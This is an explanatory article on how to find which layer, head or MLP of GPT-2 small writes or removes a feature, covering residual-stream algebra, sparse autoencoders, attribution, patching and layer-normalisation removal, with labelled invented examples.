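# Finding which layer of GPT-2 small writes or removes a feature

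## What does it mean for a layer to write or remove a feature?

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI trained on about eight million web documents and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Newer models far outperform it, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability still often use it because it is small, open and already well studied. Their field tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

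Some questions in that field are about which layer of a model does what. For example, if the model represents that a passage is in French, or that a name has already occurred once, which layer wrote that information, and does a later layer remove it? The answer depends on how the layers pass results to one another and on what we count as removal.

### How the outputs add up

For each token, GPT-2 small computes a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the sum of two learned embeddings, one for the token and one for its position, and then passes through 12 blocks in order. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes each attention layer as 12 heads whose outputs are summed. A head assigns weights to the current token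 and the earlier ones, takes the weighted mix of their vectors, transforms it linearly and adds the result to the current token's vector. Only heads carry information from one token to another. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number (a "neuron"), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 dimensions.

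Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Number the blocks 0 to 11, and write x(L) for the stream just before block L, a(L) for the attention output of block L and m(L) for its MLP output. The update equations in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, then come to this for one block:

x(L+1) = x(L) + a(L) + m(L)

Here the MLP computes m(L) from x(L) + a(L), so it already has the attention output of its own block to work with. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from the embeddings e, gives the identity on which all attribution by layer rests:

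x(L) = e + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1)

The stream that enters block 5 is therefore the exact sum of the embeddings, 60 head outputs, 5 MLP outputs and a few constant bias vectors.

The vocabulary of reading and writing comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes the residual stream as doing no processing of its own. Each component reads from the stream through a linear map and writes back by addition. What a component writes stays in the sum until another component cancels it.

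The identity is exact, but it shows only what each block added to the stream directly. It doesn't show what the stream would have been without block 2, because every later term depends on what block 2 wrote. For example, a(5) is a nonlinear function of x(5), which includes block 2's output. Finding the stream without block 2 requires intervening in the model and running it again.

There is one complication, layer normalisation. Radford and colleagues placed it at the input of every attention layer and every MLP, and added one more at the end of the model. For a vector z it computes

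LN(z) = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 numbers, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift for each of them. Normalisation acts only on the copy that the component reads, so the sum above still holds. But it means that components respond to the size of a feature relative to the whole vector. If the stream doubles in length while a feature keeps its strength, every later component receives that feature at about half its former size. Ferrando and colleagues report that the stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer in several models, which makes this kind of dilution quite ordinary. For attribution, researchers commonly hold σ fixed at the value it took in the run in question. With σ fixed, the whole step is linear apart from a constant.

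### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature here means a property of the text that the model represents, though the field has no agreed definition. Most work on the residual stream relies on what Ferrando and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, which in its simplest form holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the stream. If d is a unit vector in that direction, the strength of the feature is the dot product x · d, and a layer writes the feature by adding a vector that increases this product. Nobody has shown that the hypothesis holds for everything a model represents, but it has some experimental support. In work described in the primer, Tigges and colleagues made a model generate text of the opposite sentiment by subtracting a multiple of a "sentiment" direction from the stream.

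A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and models appear to represent many more features than that, which researchers call superposition. Feature directions therefore overlap, so a component that writes one feature also slightly changes the strength of others. Superposition also means that one cannot find the features by inspecting the 768 numbers one at a time.

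A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding them. It is a small network, trained separately from the model, that takes a stream vector x and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The encoder computes an activation f(i) for each dictionary entry i:

f(i) = max(0, w(i) · (x − b) + c(i))

The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions d(i), each in proportion to its activation:

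x̂ = b + f(1) d(1) + f(2) d(2) + … + f(n) d(n)

The reconstruction error is ε = x − x̂. Training adjusts the vectors w(i) and d(i), the shared offset b and the individual offsets c(i) to minimise the squared length of ε plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero on any given token, and the few nonzero ones are often interpretable. It also pulls all activations down, a side effect called shrinkage, so x̂ tends to be too short.

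Each SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector w(i), together with its offset c(i), determines whether the feature fires. The decoder vector d(i) is the direction the feature contributes to the rebuilt stream. The two vectors need not be parallel, and a negative c(i) sets a threshold for firing, so the feature can be inactive even when the stream has some component along d(i).

Much of the work on GPT-2 small's stream uses a public set of 12 SAEs that Joseph Bloom released in 2024, one for the stream before each block. The layer-6 SAE has 24,576 features, or 32 for each dimension of the stream, according to *6-RES-JB*, its configuration page on the feature-browsing website Neuronpedia. Between a dozen and about seventy features fire on an average token, depending on the layer. Ferrando and colleagues reproduce an example from the layer-2 SAE, a feature that fires on the word "President"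 in phrases such as "leadership of President" and promotes "Obama", "Bush" and "Donald" as the next token.

The reconstructions account for 99 per cent of the variance before block 0 and 91 to 93 per cent before blocks 7 to 11. The rest is the SAE error, ε. An early assessment by Gurnee, cited in the primer, found that these errors shift the next-token probabilities much more than random noise does. So ε may still hold information from the stream that no SAE feature captures.

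### Which block a layer number refers to

It is easy to be off by one layer here. Neuronpedia lists the layer-6 SAE's attachment point as `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`, where "pre" means that the SAE reads the stream before block 6 has added anything. It receives the embeddings and the output of blocks 0 to 5.

Suppose the SAEs for layers 0 to 4 contain nothing like feature 5/10603, the usual notation for feature 10603 of the layer-5 SAE. The layer-5 SAE reads activations from before block 5 runs, so block 4 or an earlier block must have written the feature. The missing match in the layer-4 SAE points to block 4 but doesn't prove that block 4 wrote it. Each SAE is trained separately, and the layer-4 SAE may have split the same direction over several features or left it in the reconstruction error.

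The layer-0 SAE receives only the embeddings, so its features can depend only on the token and its position. The last of the twelve SAEs reads the residual stream before block 11, so the set doesn't show what block 11 writes or removes. The primer numbers layers from 1, so its layer 5 is block 4 here.

### Attribution, ablation and patching

After block 11, the final normalisation and an output matrix (the unembedding) turn the stream into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function turns them into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each component has its own additive share in every logit:

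share of component c in the logit of token t = c · u(t)

where c stands for the component's output vector and u(t) for the column of the output matrix that belongs to t. Computing these shares is direct logit attribution. Raising all logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually ask how far a component favours one token over another, "Rome" over "Paris" for instance. The method needs only a single run of the model. It covers only the straight route from a component to the output, however, and misses everything that the component brings about through later ones. The final normalisation is a nuisance as well. Wang and colleagues left its scaling out of their dot products, having found that the available approximations were complicated and gave similar results.

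Ablation sets a component's output, or the activation of one feature, to a fixed value and then runs the rest of the model. The change in the prediction measures how much the prediction depended on that component or feature. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary choice of value, because later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant, and their own zero ablations gave noisy results. They instead used the mean over a set of similar sentences with unrelated names. Mean ablation removes information that varies across those sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

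In activation patching, the replacement value comes from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its MLP outputs, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one of the saved outputs swapped in, and checks how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the landmark's identity affects the prediction. Because both prompts are in English and state a location, patching does not detect components that deal only with those shared facts, whereas ablation would disrupt them too.

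A positive patching result is fairly easy to interpret, but a null result is much harder, because a component can carry relevant information even when patching it alone does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this happens when the new answer requires two components to change together, or when either of two components is enough to sustain the old answer. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to such methods for non-experts, states that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but these cases are exceptions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing the direction of the patch with these cases in mind. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether they are necessary for the behaviour, and copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

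### Removing by adding

Components can only add to the stream, so they can't delete anything directly. To remove a feature with strength s along the direction d, a component has to add the vector −s d. If s varies between texts, the component must first obtain it, most simply by reading the feature it will cancel.

Elhage and colleagues conjectured that some components routinely remove features because the residual stream has limited room. An MLP typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. (In GPT-2 small the ratio reaches 48 by the end.) A model would therefore benefit from components that clear out what is no longer needed. The researchers called this role memory management and had seen hints of it in the weights. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing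 almost opposite to their input weights, so they write the negative of what they read. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and had large negative eigenvalues in the matrix that maps what they read to what they write, so in effect they write back a copy with its sign flipped.

They presented these only as hints, and allowed that such components might delete information in some contexts and not in others. Weights of this shape show that a component could erase information, but not what or how much it erases on real text. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* later provided concrete evidence of clean-up in a four-layer model, along with prompts on which the clean-up makes direct logit attribution misleading.

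### Four meanings of "removed"

Saying that a feature "has been removed" is less precise than saying that a vector has been cancelled, because people make the claim on four different grounds. The strength x · d may have fallen. The SAE feature may have stopped firing. A probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the property from the stream vector, may no longer be able to predict it. Or the later layers may have stopped using the property, even if some of it remains in the stream.

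An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and there is no normalisation. At the input to one block, the stream is (4, 0) for French text and (0, 0) for English text, so the first number carries the feature "this is French". An SAE feature for French has the activation max(0, first number − 2). There is only one attention head after this block, and it reads only the first number.

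| What the block does | Strength in French text | SAE activation in French text | Can a probe tell the languages apart? | Does the later head's output depend on the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds (−1, 0) to French text | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Adds (−3, 0) to French text | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes, weakly |
| Adds (−4, 4) to French text | 0 | 0 | Yes, from the second number | No |
| Adds (4, 0) to English text | 4 | 2 | No | No |
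| Adds nothing, and the later head reads only the second number | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Adds (−4, 0) to French text | 0 | 0 | No | No |

All four senses agree only in the last row. When the block adds (−3, 0), anyone counting SAE features will record the feature as gone, although the later head still receives a usable signal. When it adds (−4, 4), the information moves to a new direction, where another SAE feature may well pick it up, so "transformed" is a better word than "removed". When the block writes to English text, nothing is subtracted, the strength in French text is unchanged and the SAE feature still fires. But the information is gone, because every text now has the same first number.

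Different methods therefore test different claims. Dot products with d measure how strongly the feature is present, and SAE activations measure whether it fires. Probes measure whether the property can be decoded, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe is not evidence that the model uses the property. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues, cited in the primer, erased a property from the stream so that no linear classifier could detect it, then checked whether the model's predictions changed.

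All four senses also apply to one token position at a time. For example, if a head in block 3 copies the "this is French" feature from one token to the next and block 4 then cancels the feature at the original token, the copy remains at the next token, where later heads can read it.

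## How much of a feature did each earlier layer contribute?

An SAE's encoder is linear until it applies its threshold, and the stream it reads is an exact sum of component outputs. One can therefore easily split a feature's value on a given token into exact contributions from each earlier component, though these contributions are easy to misread.

### Splitting one activation

Before applying its threshold, the layer-6 SAE computes a value for feature i called the pre-activation:

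p(i) = w(i) · (x(6) − b) + c(i)

Let o(L) stand for everything that block L adds to the stream, a(L) + m(L). Writing x(6) out as a sum gives

p(i) = w(i) · e + w(i) · o(0) + w(i) · o(1) + … + w(i) · o(5) + B(i)

where B(i) = c(i) − w(i) · b is a bias that is the same for every text. Each of the other terms is the direct contribution of one source, a name that comes from Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same algebra to SAEs trained on attention outputs and called it direct feature attribution, by analogy with direct logit attribution.

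The split needs only one run of the model. It uses the actual stream rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. A block's term can be divided into attention and MLP terms, and the attention term into one term per head.

Here is an invented example for one layer-6 feature on one token:

| Source | Direct contribution |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.2 |
| Block 0 | 0.5 |
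| Block 1 | 0.1 |
| Block 2 | −0.1 |
| Block 3 | 4.0 |
| Block 4 | 1.2 |
| Block 5 | −0.4 |
| **Total from the stream** | **5.5** |
| Bias | −1.5 |
| **Activation** | **4.0** |

Block 3 supplies 4.0 of the 5.5, or 73 per cent. Subtracting its contribution lowers the feature's activation to zero, because the remaining 1.5 is just enough to cancel the bias. Block 4 supplies only 22 per cent of the total, but subtracting its contribution lowers the activation from 4.0 to 2.8, a drop of 30 per cent. The activation falls by a larger proportion than the total because the bias subtracts the same 1.5 however much the blocks supply.

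Percentages also depend on the denominator. Block 3's 4.0 is 73 per cent of the stream total, 67 per cent of the positive contributions and 100 per cent of the activation. Ge and colleagues measured shares well above 100 per cent in GPT-2 small for a feature in block 1's attention output that fires inside square brackets. Their string had one pair of brackets nested in another. A single opening-bracket feature from block 0's MLP supplied 104 per cent of the activation at tokens in the outer pair, 103 per cent inside the inner pair and 314 per cent just after the inner pair had closed. The last figure is probably so high because a closing-bracket feature pushes the activation down, so the opening bracket's contribution is divided by a small remainder. Reporting the contributions themselves, together with the bias, is safer.

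The split also measures everything against zero, which may not be the comparison one wants. Suppose block 0 contributes its 0.5 on every token of every text. That 0.5 helps the feature over its threshold but has nothing to do with why the feature fires here and not elsewhere. Comparing two texts solves this. The difference between their pre-activations splits in the same way, and the bias drops out:

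p(i) on text A − p(i) on text B = the sum over all sources of w(i) · (output on A − output on B)

If block 3 contributes 4.0 on text A and 0.2 on text B, it accounts for 3.8 of the difference, and block 0 accounts for none of it.

### Encoder direction or decoder direction

The calculation above projects each block's output on the encoder vector w(i). One can project on the decoder direction d(i) instead, and that splits exactly too:

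x(6) · d(i) = e · d(i) + o(0) · d(i) + … + o(5) · d(i)

This version measures how much each block changed the feature's strength in the stream, without a bias or threshold. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder vector alone, and argues for treating the feature as the encoder and decoder vectors together. The choice matters for attribution because projections onto the two vectors can single out different layers.

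The reason is that feature directions overlap. In an invented residual stream of two numbers, two features have decoder directions d(1) = (1, 0) and d(2) = (0.6, 0.8). An encoder vector that detects feature 1 without responding to feature 2 must be perpendicular to d(2), for example w(1) = (1, −0.75). Block 2 writes two units of feature 1, the vector (2, 0), and block 4 writes five units of feature 2, the vector (3, 4).

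| Contribution to feature 1 | Block 2 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on the decoder direction d(1) | 2 | 3 |
| Projection on the encoder vector w(1) | 2 | 0 |

Measuring with the encoder vector gives block 2 as the only source of feature 1, because the encoder vector subtracts the overlap with feature 2. Measuring with the decoder direction includes that overlap, which makes block 4 look like the main source of feature 1 even though it wrote only feature 2.

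The encoder projection explains why the SAE feature fired, but the decoder projection is better for finding what a later component would receive if it read along the decoder direction. A later head that reads along (1, 0), for example, receives all five units, three of them from block 4, whatever the SAE feature does. A real encoder vector also cannot cancel every overlap as neatly as the one in this example, because the layer-6 SAE has far more features than the stream has dimensions, and no vector can be perpendicular to nearly all of them. A small contribution of either sign may therefore be a by-product of something else the block wrote.

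*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors in an SAE trained on text embeddings. The cosine was lower for features that closely resembled another feature, as one would expect if the encoder has to compensate for the overlap. At a cosine of 0.57, the part of the encoder vector perpendicular to the decoder direction has 82 per cent of the encoder vector's length, so a block could contribute a good deal to the pre-activation while writing nothing along d(i). The mean cosine may differ for GPT-2 small's residual stream.

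The overlap can also be asymmetric. The dot product of two decoder directions is the same in either order, but *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that with encoder and decoder vectors, w(i) · d(j) need not equal w(j) · d(i). For instance, writing a "Quebec" feature could raise the pre-activation of a "French" feature even if writing "French" had no effect on "Quebec".

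When the two projections disagree, it helps to know what else the block wrote. Ge and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs, and a related kind of network for the MLPs, so that they could divide each output into features of its own. If an earlier feature j has activation f(j), its direct contribution to feature i is

f(j) × (w(i) · d(j))

In the example, this would show that block 4's three units along d(1) came entirely from feature 2. The method leaves an error term for each component, and the researchers had no interpretation for these terms.

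### A direct contribution is not an origin

The split assigns each contribution to the component that added the vector, even if that component was only responding to an earlier one. In the first example, block 4's contribution of 1.2 may come from an MLP that only strengthens a signal from block 3.

Suppose we remove block 3's output and rerun the later blocks. In this invented case, block 4 then contributes 0.2 instead of 1.2, and block 5 contributes 0 instead of −0.4. The stream total falls to 0.9 and the pre-activation falls from 4.0 to −0.6, so block 3's total effect on the pre-activation is 4.6. Its direct contribution accounts for 4.0 of this. It also contributes 1.0 through block 4 and −0.4 through block 5, and these two indirect effects can't be calculated from the original table.

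Block 3's contribution of 4.0 may also depend on something that block 0 wrote, or one of block 3's heads may have copied the information from an earlier token, where another block wrote it. In either case, block 3 still wrote the feature at this token, but the information in it came from an earlier block.

Several methods try to trace contributions further back by holding some of the model's non-linear parts fixed. Kissane and colleagues fix the attention weights and the normalisation, which makes each attention output linear in the earlier streams and lets them repeat the split from layer to layer. Their tool for GPT-2 small follows only routes from attention to attention, because the MLP's non-linear function prevents the same linear split.

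To trace features through the MLPs, Ge and colleagues replace each one with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. For a given text and fixed attention weights, the links between active features are then exactly linear in the substitute network. These links are partly an approximation to GPT-2 small, because the transcoders account for 94 per cent of the variance in block 0's MLP output but only 73 to 86 per cent in the later blocks.

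*DePass* (2025) keeps the original MLPs. It splits every stream vector into additive parts and carries each part through the remaining layers, with attention scores and MLP activations fixed at their values from the original run. This could assign part of block 4's 1.2 to block 3.

That portion still differs from the amount that would disappear without block 3. For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, u − 1), where u is its input, and receives 0.8 from block 1 and 0.8 from block 3. Its output is 0.6. With the neuron's state held fixed, the natural split gives each block half the credit. But removing either block reduces the output to zero, because the remaining 0.8 is below the neuron's threshold. Ge and colleagues acknowledge more generally that such a split is not very informative unless one also explains what determined the parts held constant. They then split the attention scores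 into contributions from pairs of features.

### What layer normalisation changes

Layer normalisation does not affect the split for an SAE that reads the raw stream, because the model normalises only the copies that its components read. But some SAEs rescale their inputs, as in the work of Ge and colleagues, who scale every input to a length of √768 (about 27.7) before encoding it. Each source's contribution then depends on the length of the whole vector, so the split is linear only if that length is held fixed.

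Normalisation matters more for how block 6 uses the feature. Block 6 reads each feature relative to the size of the whole stream, so an earlier block can weaken a feature's effect there by adding a long vector perpendicular to d(i). The decoder split doesn't count this as a change in the feature's strength.

The final normalisation causes a similar error in direct logit attribution. Let r be the stream after block 11, o the output of one component, σ the standard deviation of r, and σ′ the standard deviation after subtracting o. Leave out the mean, and absorb the learned scale γ into the output column u(t). The component's true direct effect on the logit of token t is the logit with o present minus the logit with o subtracted and the normalisation recomputed:

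direct effect = r · u(t) / σ − (r − o) · u(t) / σ′

A little rearranging gives

direct effect = o · u(t) / σ + (r − o) · u(t) × (1/σ − 1/σ′)

Direct logit attribution with σ held fixed keeps only o · u(t) / σ. It omits the component's effect on σ, which rescales the contribution of the rest of the stream. The omitted term can be large even if σ hardly changes. For example, suppose that, before the division, the component contributes 1 and the rest of the stream contributes 10, and that σ is 2 with the component and 1.9 without it. Direct logit attribution gives 0.5, but the true direct effect is 11/2 − 10/1.9, or about 0.24.

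*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this discrepancy in the logit of the correct next token for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The mean absolute discrepancy was 49 per cent of the mean size of the true direct effect (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent). This is an average, so the error can be larger or smaller for individual heads. It was also measured on the logit of a single token, so it includes any error that is the same for all tokens, which would cancel in the usual comparison between two of them.

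Fixing σ remains standard practice. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does so to split the logit difference between two tokens by layer and feature, and in one example the contributions add up to within 0.04 of the true difference of 4.31. This agreement does not show that removing any one component would change the logits by its share, because with σ fixed the shares should sum to roughly the right total either way. Baroni and colleagues' comparison checks each component separately. The exact direct effect takes little compute because it requires only a new final normalisation, not a new run of the blocks. However, the effects of the separate components no longer sum to the logit.

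### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Another way around the problem is to study a model without layer normalisation. The only non-linear step in layer normalisation is the division by σ, and one can fold the mean subtraction and the learned scale and shift into neighbouring weights. Heimersheim showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can remove the division from GPT-2, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of the model.

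The method replaces σ with a constant equal to its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once damages the model irreparably, so the method changes one normalisation step at a time, with fine-tuning in between. It starts with the inputs to the MLPs, then moves to the inputs to attention, and then to the final normalisation. An extra training penalty keeps σ similar across token positions. For GPT-2 small, the process takes 300 training steps.

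Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead fade out all the chosen normalisation steps together, using a single gate that falls gradually from 1 to 0. They found that the final normalisation has a special role because it keeps the output the same when the last stream vector gets longer. Without it, training can lower the loss by inflating the logits whenever the correct token is already ahead, so they add a penalty that ties the vector's length to a fixed target.

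The table gives the cross-entropy loss of GPT-2 small on three sets of text (lower is better). The Pile is a large public text collection. Its filtered version omits sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the fine-tuning data.

| Version of GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
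| No normalisation, Baroni and colleagues | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Final normalisation only, Kanavalau and colleagues | 3.058 | 2.838 | 2.837 |
| No normalisation, Kanavalau and colleagues | 3.069 | 2.833 | 2.842 |

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers the loss there by itself, so the fair comparison is with the fine-tuned model that kept its normalisation. Baroni and colleagues' version has a loss 0.067 higher than that control on OpenWebText, so it gives the correct token about 6.5 per cent less probability on a geometric average. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. For GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, the loss was only 0.025 higher on OpenWebText, but the average loss on the unfiltered Pile rose to 130 because the model was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences.

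Baroni and colleagues first concluded that layer normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 ICLR version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that normalisation is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The persistent gap and the failures of GPT-2 XL support this narrower claim better.

Direct logit attribution matches the true direct effect exactly when the final normalisation is removed. This follows from the algebra, and Baroni and colleagues measured an error of 0 per cent. Their control, which they fine-tuned with normalisation in place, had an error of 58 per cent, so fine-tuning alone does not produce the improvement. The version by Kanavalau and colleagues that keeps the final normalisation would not produce it either, because the error arises at that step.

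Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching all at once, without a separate run for each replaced activation. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each activation by the change in that activation between two prompts. Many researchers had blamed layer normalisation for its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name, patching the residual stream before each block. Removing normalisation did not help: averaged over layers, the improvement in their error score was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The remaining possible causes are the other non-linear parts, the attention weights and the MLPs, which also make the origin of a contribution hard to trace. Removing normalisation makes the last step to the logits exact, but block 4 can still depend on block 3 in a non-linear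 way.

The altered models also work somewhat differently inside. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but raise or lower all logits almost equally. These neurons make the model's predictions more or less certain by changing σ. Setting each neuron to its average value changed the loss in the original model but not in the version without normalisation. That version was also more confident overall, with the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using these models as stand-ins for the originals. The layer that writes a feature in an altered model may not be the one that writes it in GPT-2 small.

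## Which part of a layer did the writing, and from which token?

In the invented example above, block 3 supplied 4.0 of the 5.5 units behind a layer-6 feature. Block 3 has 12 attention heads and an MLP whose outputs add up, so the 4.0 divides exactly into 13 contributions and a small constant. Say one head supplied 3.1, the other 11 heads 0.3 between them, and the MLP 0.6. One can then split the head's 3.1 by the token each part came from. The MLP's 0.6 can't be split exactly in this way, so researchers train a substitute network that is easier to trace.

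### Splitting a head's contribution by token

At token t, a head computes an attention weight A(t, s) for every token s up to and including t. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then writes a weighted sum:

head output at t = the sum over all s of A(t, s) × M LN(x(s))

Here x(s) is the stream at token s just before the block. M is the product of two of the head's matrices, one that reduces the normalised stream to 64 numbers and one that turns those back into 768. If the attention weights stay fixed, the head's contribution to feature i is also a sum over tokens, apart from a constant:

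contribution of token s = A(t, s) × (w(i) · M LN(x(s)))

The first factor is the share of the head's attention that goes to s. The second is what the feature would receive if the head attended to nothing else. The 3.1 might split like this:

| Source token | Attention weight | Received at full attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the text | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| "Paris" | 0.25 | 12.0 | 3.00 |
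| All others | 0.05 | −0.8 | −0.04 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **3.10** |

The first token supplied less than 5 per cent of the total, although it would look like the main source from the attention weights alone.

Kissane and colleagues built this split into their SAEs. They took the 64-number vectors of a layer's 12 heads, before the output matrix, joined them into one vector of 768 numbers and trained the SAE on that. Every feature's encoder and decoder vectors therefore fall into 12 slices, one per head. The encoder slices split the feature's activation on a given text exactly by head. The decoder slices give a rougher answer that needs no text at all:

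share of head k = length of decoder slice k / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

This is only a proxy, partly because the lengths are measured before the output matrix is applied, and that matrix can stretch some heads' vectors more than others.

A feature can come almost entirely from one head, or from several. In a two-layer model that Kissane and colleagues also studied, a single head accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in a feature for the word "board". The feature fires when a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again. Predicting that a sequence will continue as it did before is called induction, and heads that do it are induction heads. In the same model, however, three heads each accounted for more than 10 per cent of a feature that fires in questions beginning with "Which".

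The split also doesn't show why the head attended to "Paris". With another word there, the head might have attended elsewhere, and the feature could have lost more or less than 3.0.

### Following a copy back to its source

If the head in block 3 only copied the feature from "Paris", one can look for the block that first computed it by splitting the stream at "Paris" in turn. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically for GPT-2 small. Starting from an attention feature, it finds the source tokens, the stream SAE features at those tokens and the components that wrote those features. It then repeats the process from any attention layer among those components.

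In one of their examples, they looked at the top feature in block 10's attention output at the last token of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". It received 0.52 from the token "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave", while the marker at the start of the text contributed −0.27. They then split one of the stream features at "is" by component. Its largest contributions were 3.14 from block 5's MLP, 2.61 from block 2's attention and 2.21 from block 3's attention, and part of what block 2 wrote was a feature that fires on the token after "Dave". Block 2 had therefore moved information about the name to "is", and block 10 copied it from there to the last token. Someone who split only the stream at the last token would see block 10 as the source of that information.

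The example shows that such a route exists, but it may contribute little. The stream feature in the trace supplied 0.06 of the 0.52 that came from "is". The SAE's reconstruction error supplied 0.13, more than any single feature. The trace also stops at block 5's MLP, the largest of the three sources.

### What the heads of each block write

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues also took the ten features with the largest share by decoder slice, and Krzyzanowski read the texts on which those features fire most strongly. A head's name gives its block and then its number within that block, both counted from 0, so head 9.1 is the second head of block 9.

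| Blocks | What the characteristic features respond to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens and two-token patterns, then specific verbs and fragments of names | 0.1: variants of "of"; 3.0: repeated tokens |
| 4 | More complex grammar, such as families of active verbs | 4.5: statements that something is typical or extreme; 4.11: the previous token |
| 5–6 | Induction; the other heads are harder to interpret | 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9: induction |
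| 7–8 | Actions taken, reasons, time and distance | 7.9: phrases such as "just because"; 8.5: "either A or B" |
| 9 | The most complex concepts | 9.2: completions about topics such as discrimination and safety |
| 10 | Physical and spatial properties, tense, counterfactuals | 10.5: "if", "would have" |
| 11 | Mostly grammatical adjustments and two-token completions | 11.3: long-range context |

The features tend to become more abstract up to about block 9 and then become syntactic again. However, later blocks still write single-token features, and head 0.9 already tracks long-range context, such as whether the text is a sequential list.

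The table is based on only ten features per head, ranked by a proxy and judged by eye. The ranking favours features that depend on a single head, so it can miss features that several heads write together. The SAEs also vary in quality. When Kissane and colleagues replaced an attention layer's output with its SAE reconstruction, the model kept 76 to 99 per cent of the performance it loses when that output is set to zero. They found 60 to 97 per cent of sampled features interpretable, depending on the layer. The lowest figure is for block 8, where the sample of 30 features gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41 to 77 per cent.

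Identifying a head also tells you more about where a feature was written than about what the head does. All ten features were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of heads do at least two jobs. Head 10.2, for instance, copies digits and completes web addresses. They checked this without SAEs by ablating each head in block 10 in turn, and removing 10.2 hurt the model most on both tasks.

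Two heads can also do nearly the same job under different conditions. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but the SAE features of 5.1 suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens in a row before it acts. Kissane and colleagues tested this on random repeated sequences. The attention from 5.1 to the token due to come next rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once two or more tokens matched, while the attention from 5.5 was already at 0.7 with a single match. They then corrupted real text with longer matches so that only one token still matched. Average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 for 5.1, but was still 0.43 for 5.5. The prediction from the SAE features held up in experiments that did not use them, which is much better evidence than reading example texts.

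### Why an MLP has no exact split

An MLP's output is also an exact sum. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so we can calculate exactly how much each neuron contributed to a feature. However, a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of everything it receives, so it does not divide into one part for each source.

Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, u), where u is its total input, and a "French" feature adds 2 to u. (GPT-2 uses a smoother function, but the problem is the same.) In a text where the other sources supply 1, the feature raises the output from 1 to 3. In a text where they supply −3, the output is 0 with or without the feature. The feature's effect on this neuron therefore depends on the text, and no single number describes it. By contrast, if a head's attention weights are fixed, doubling what it receives from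 a token always doubles what it passes on from that token.

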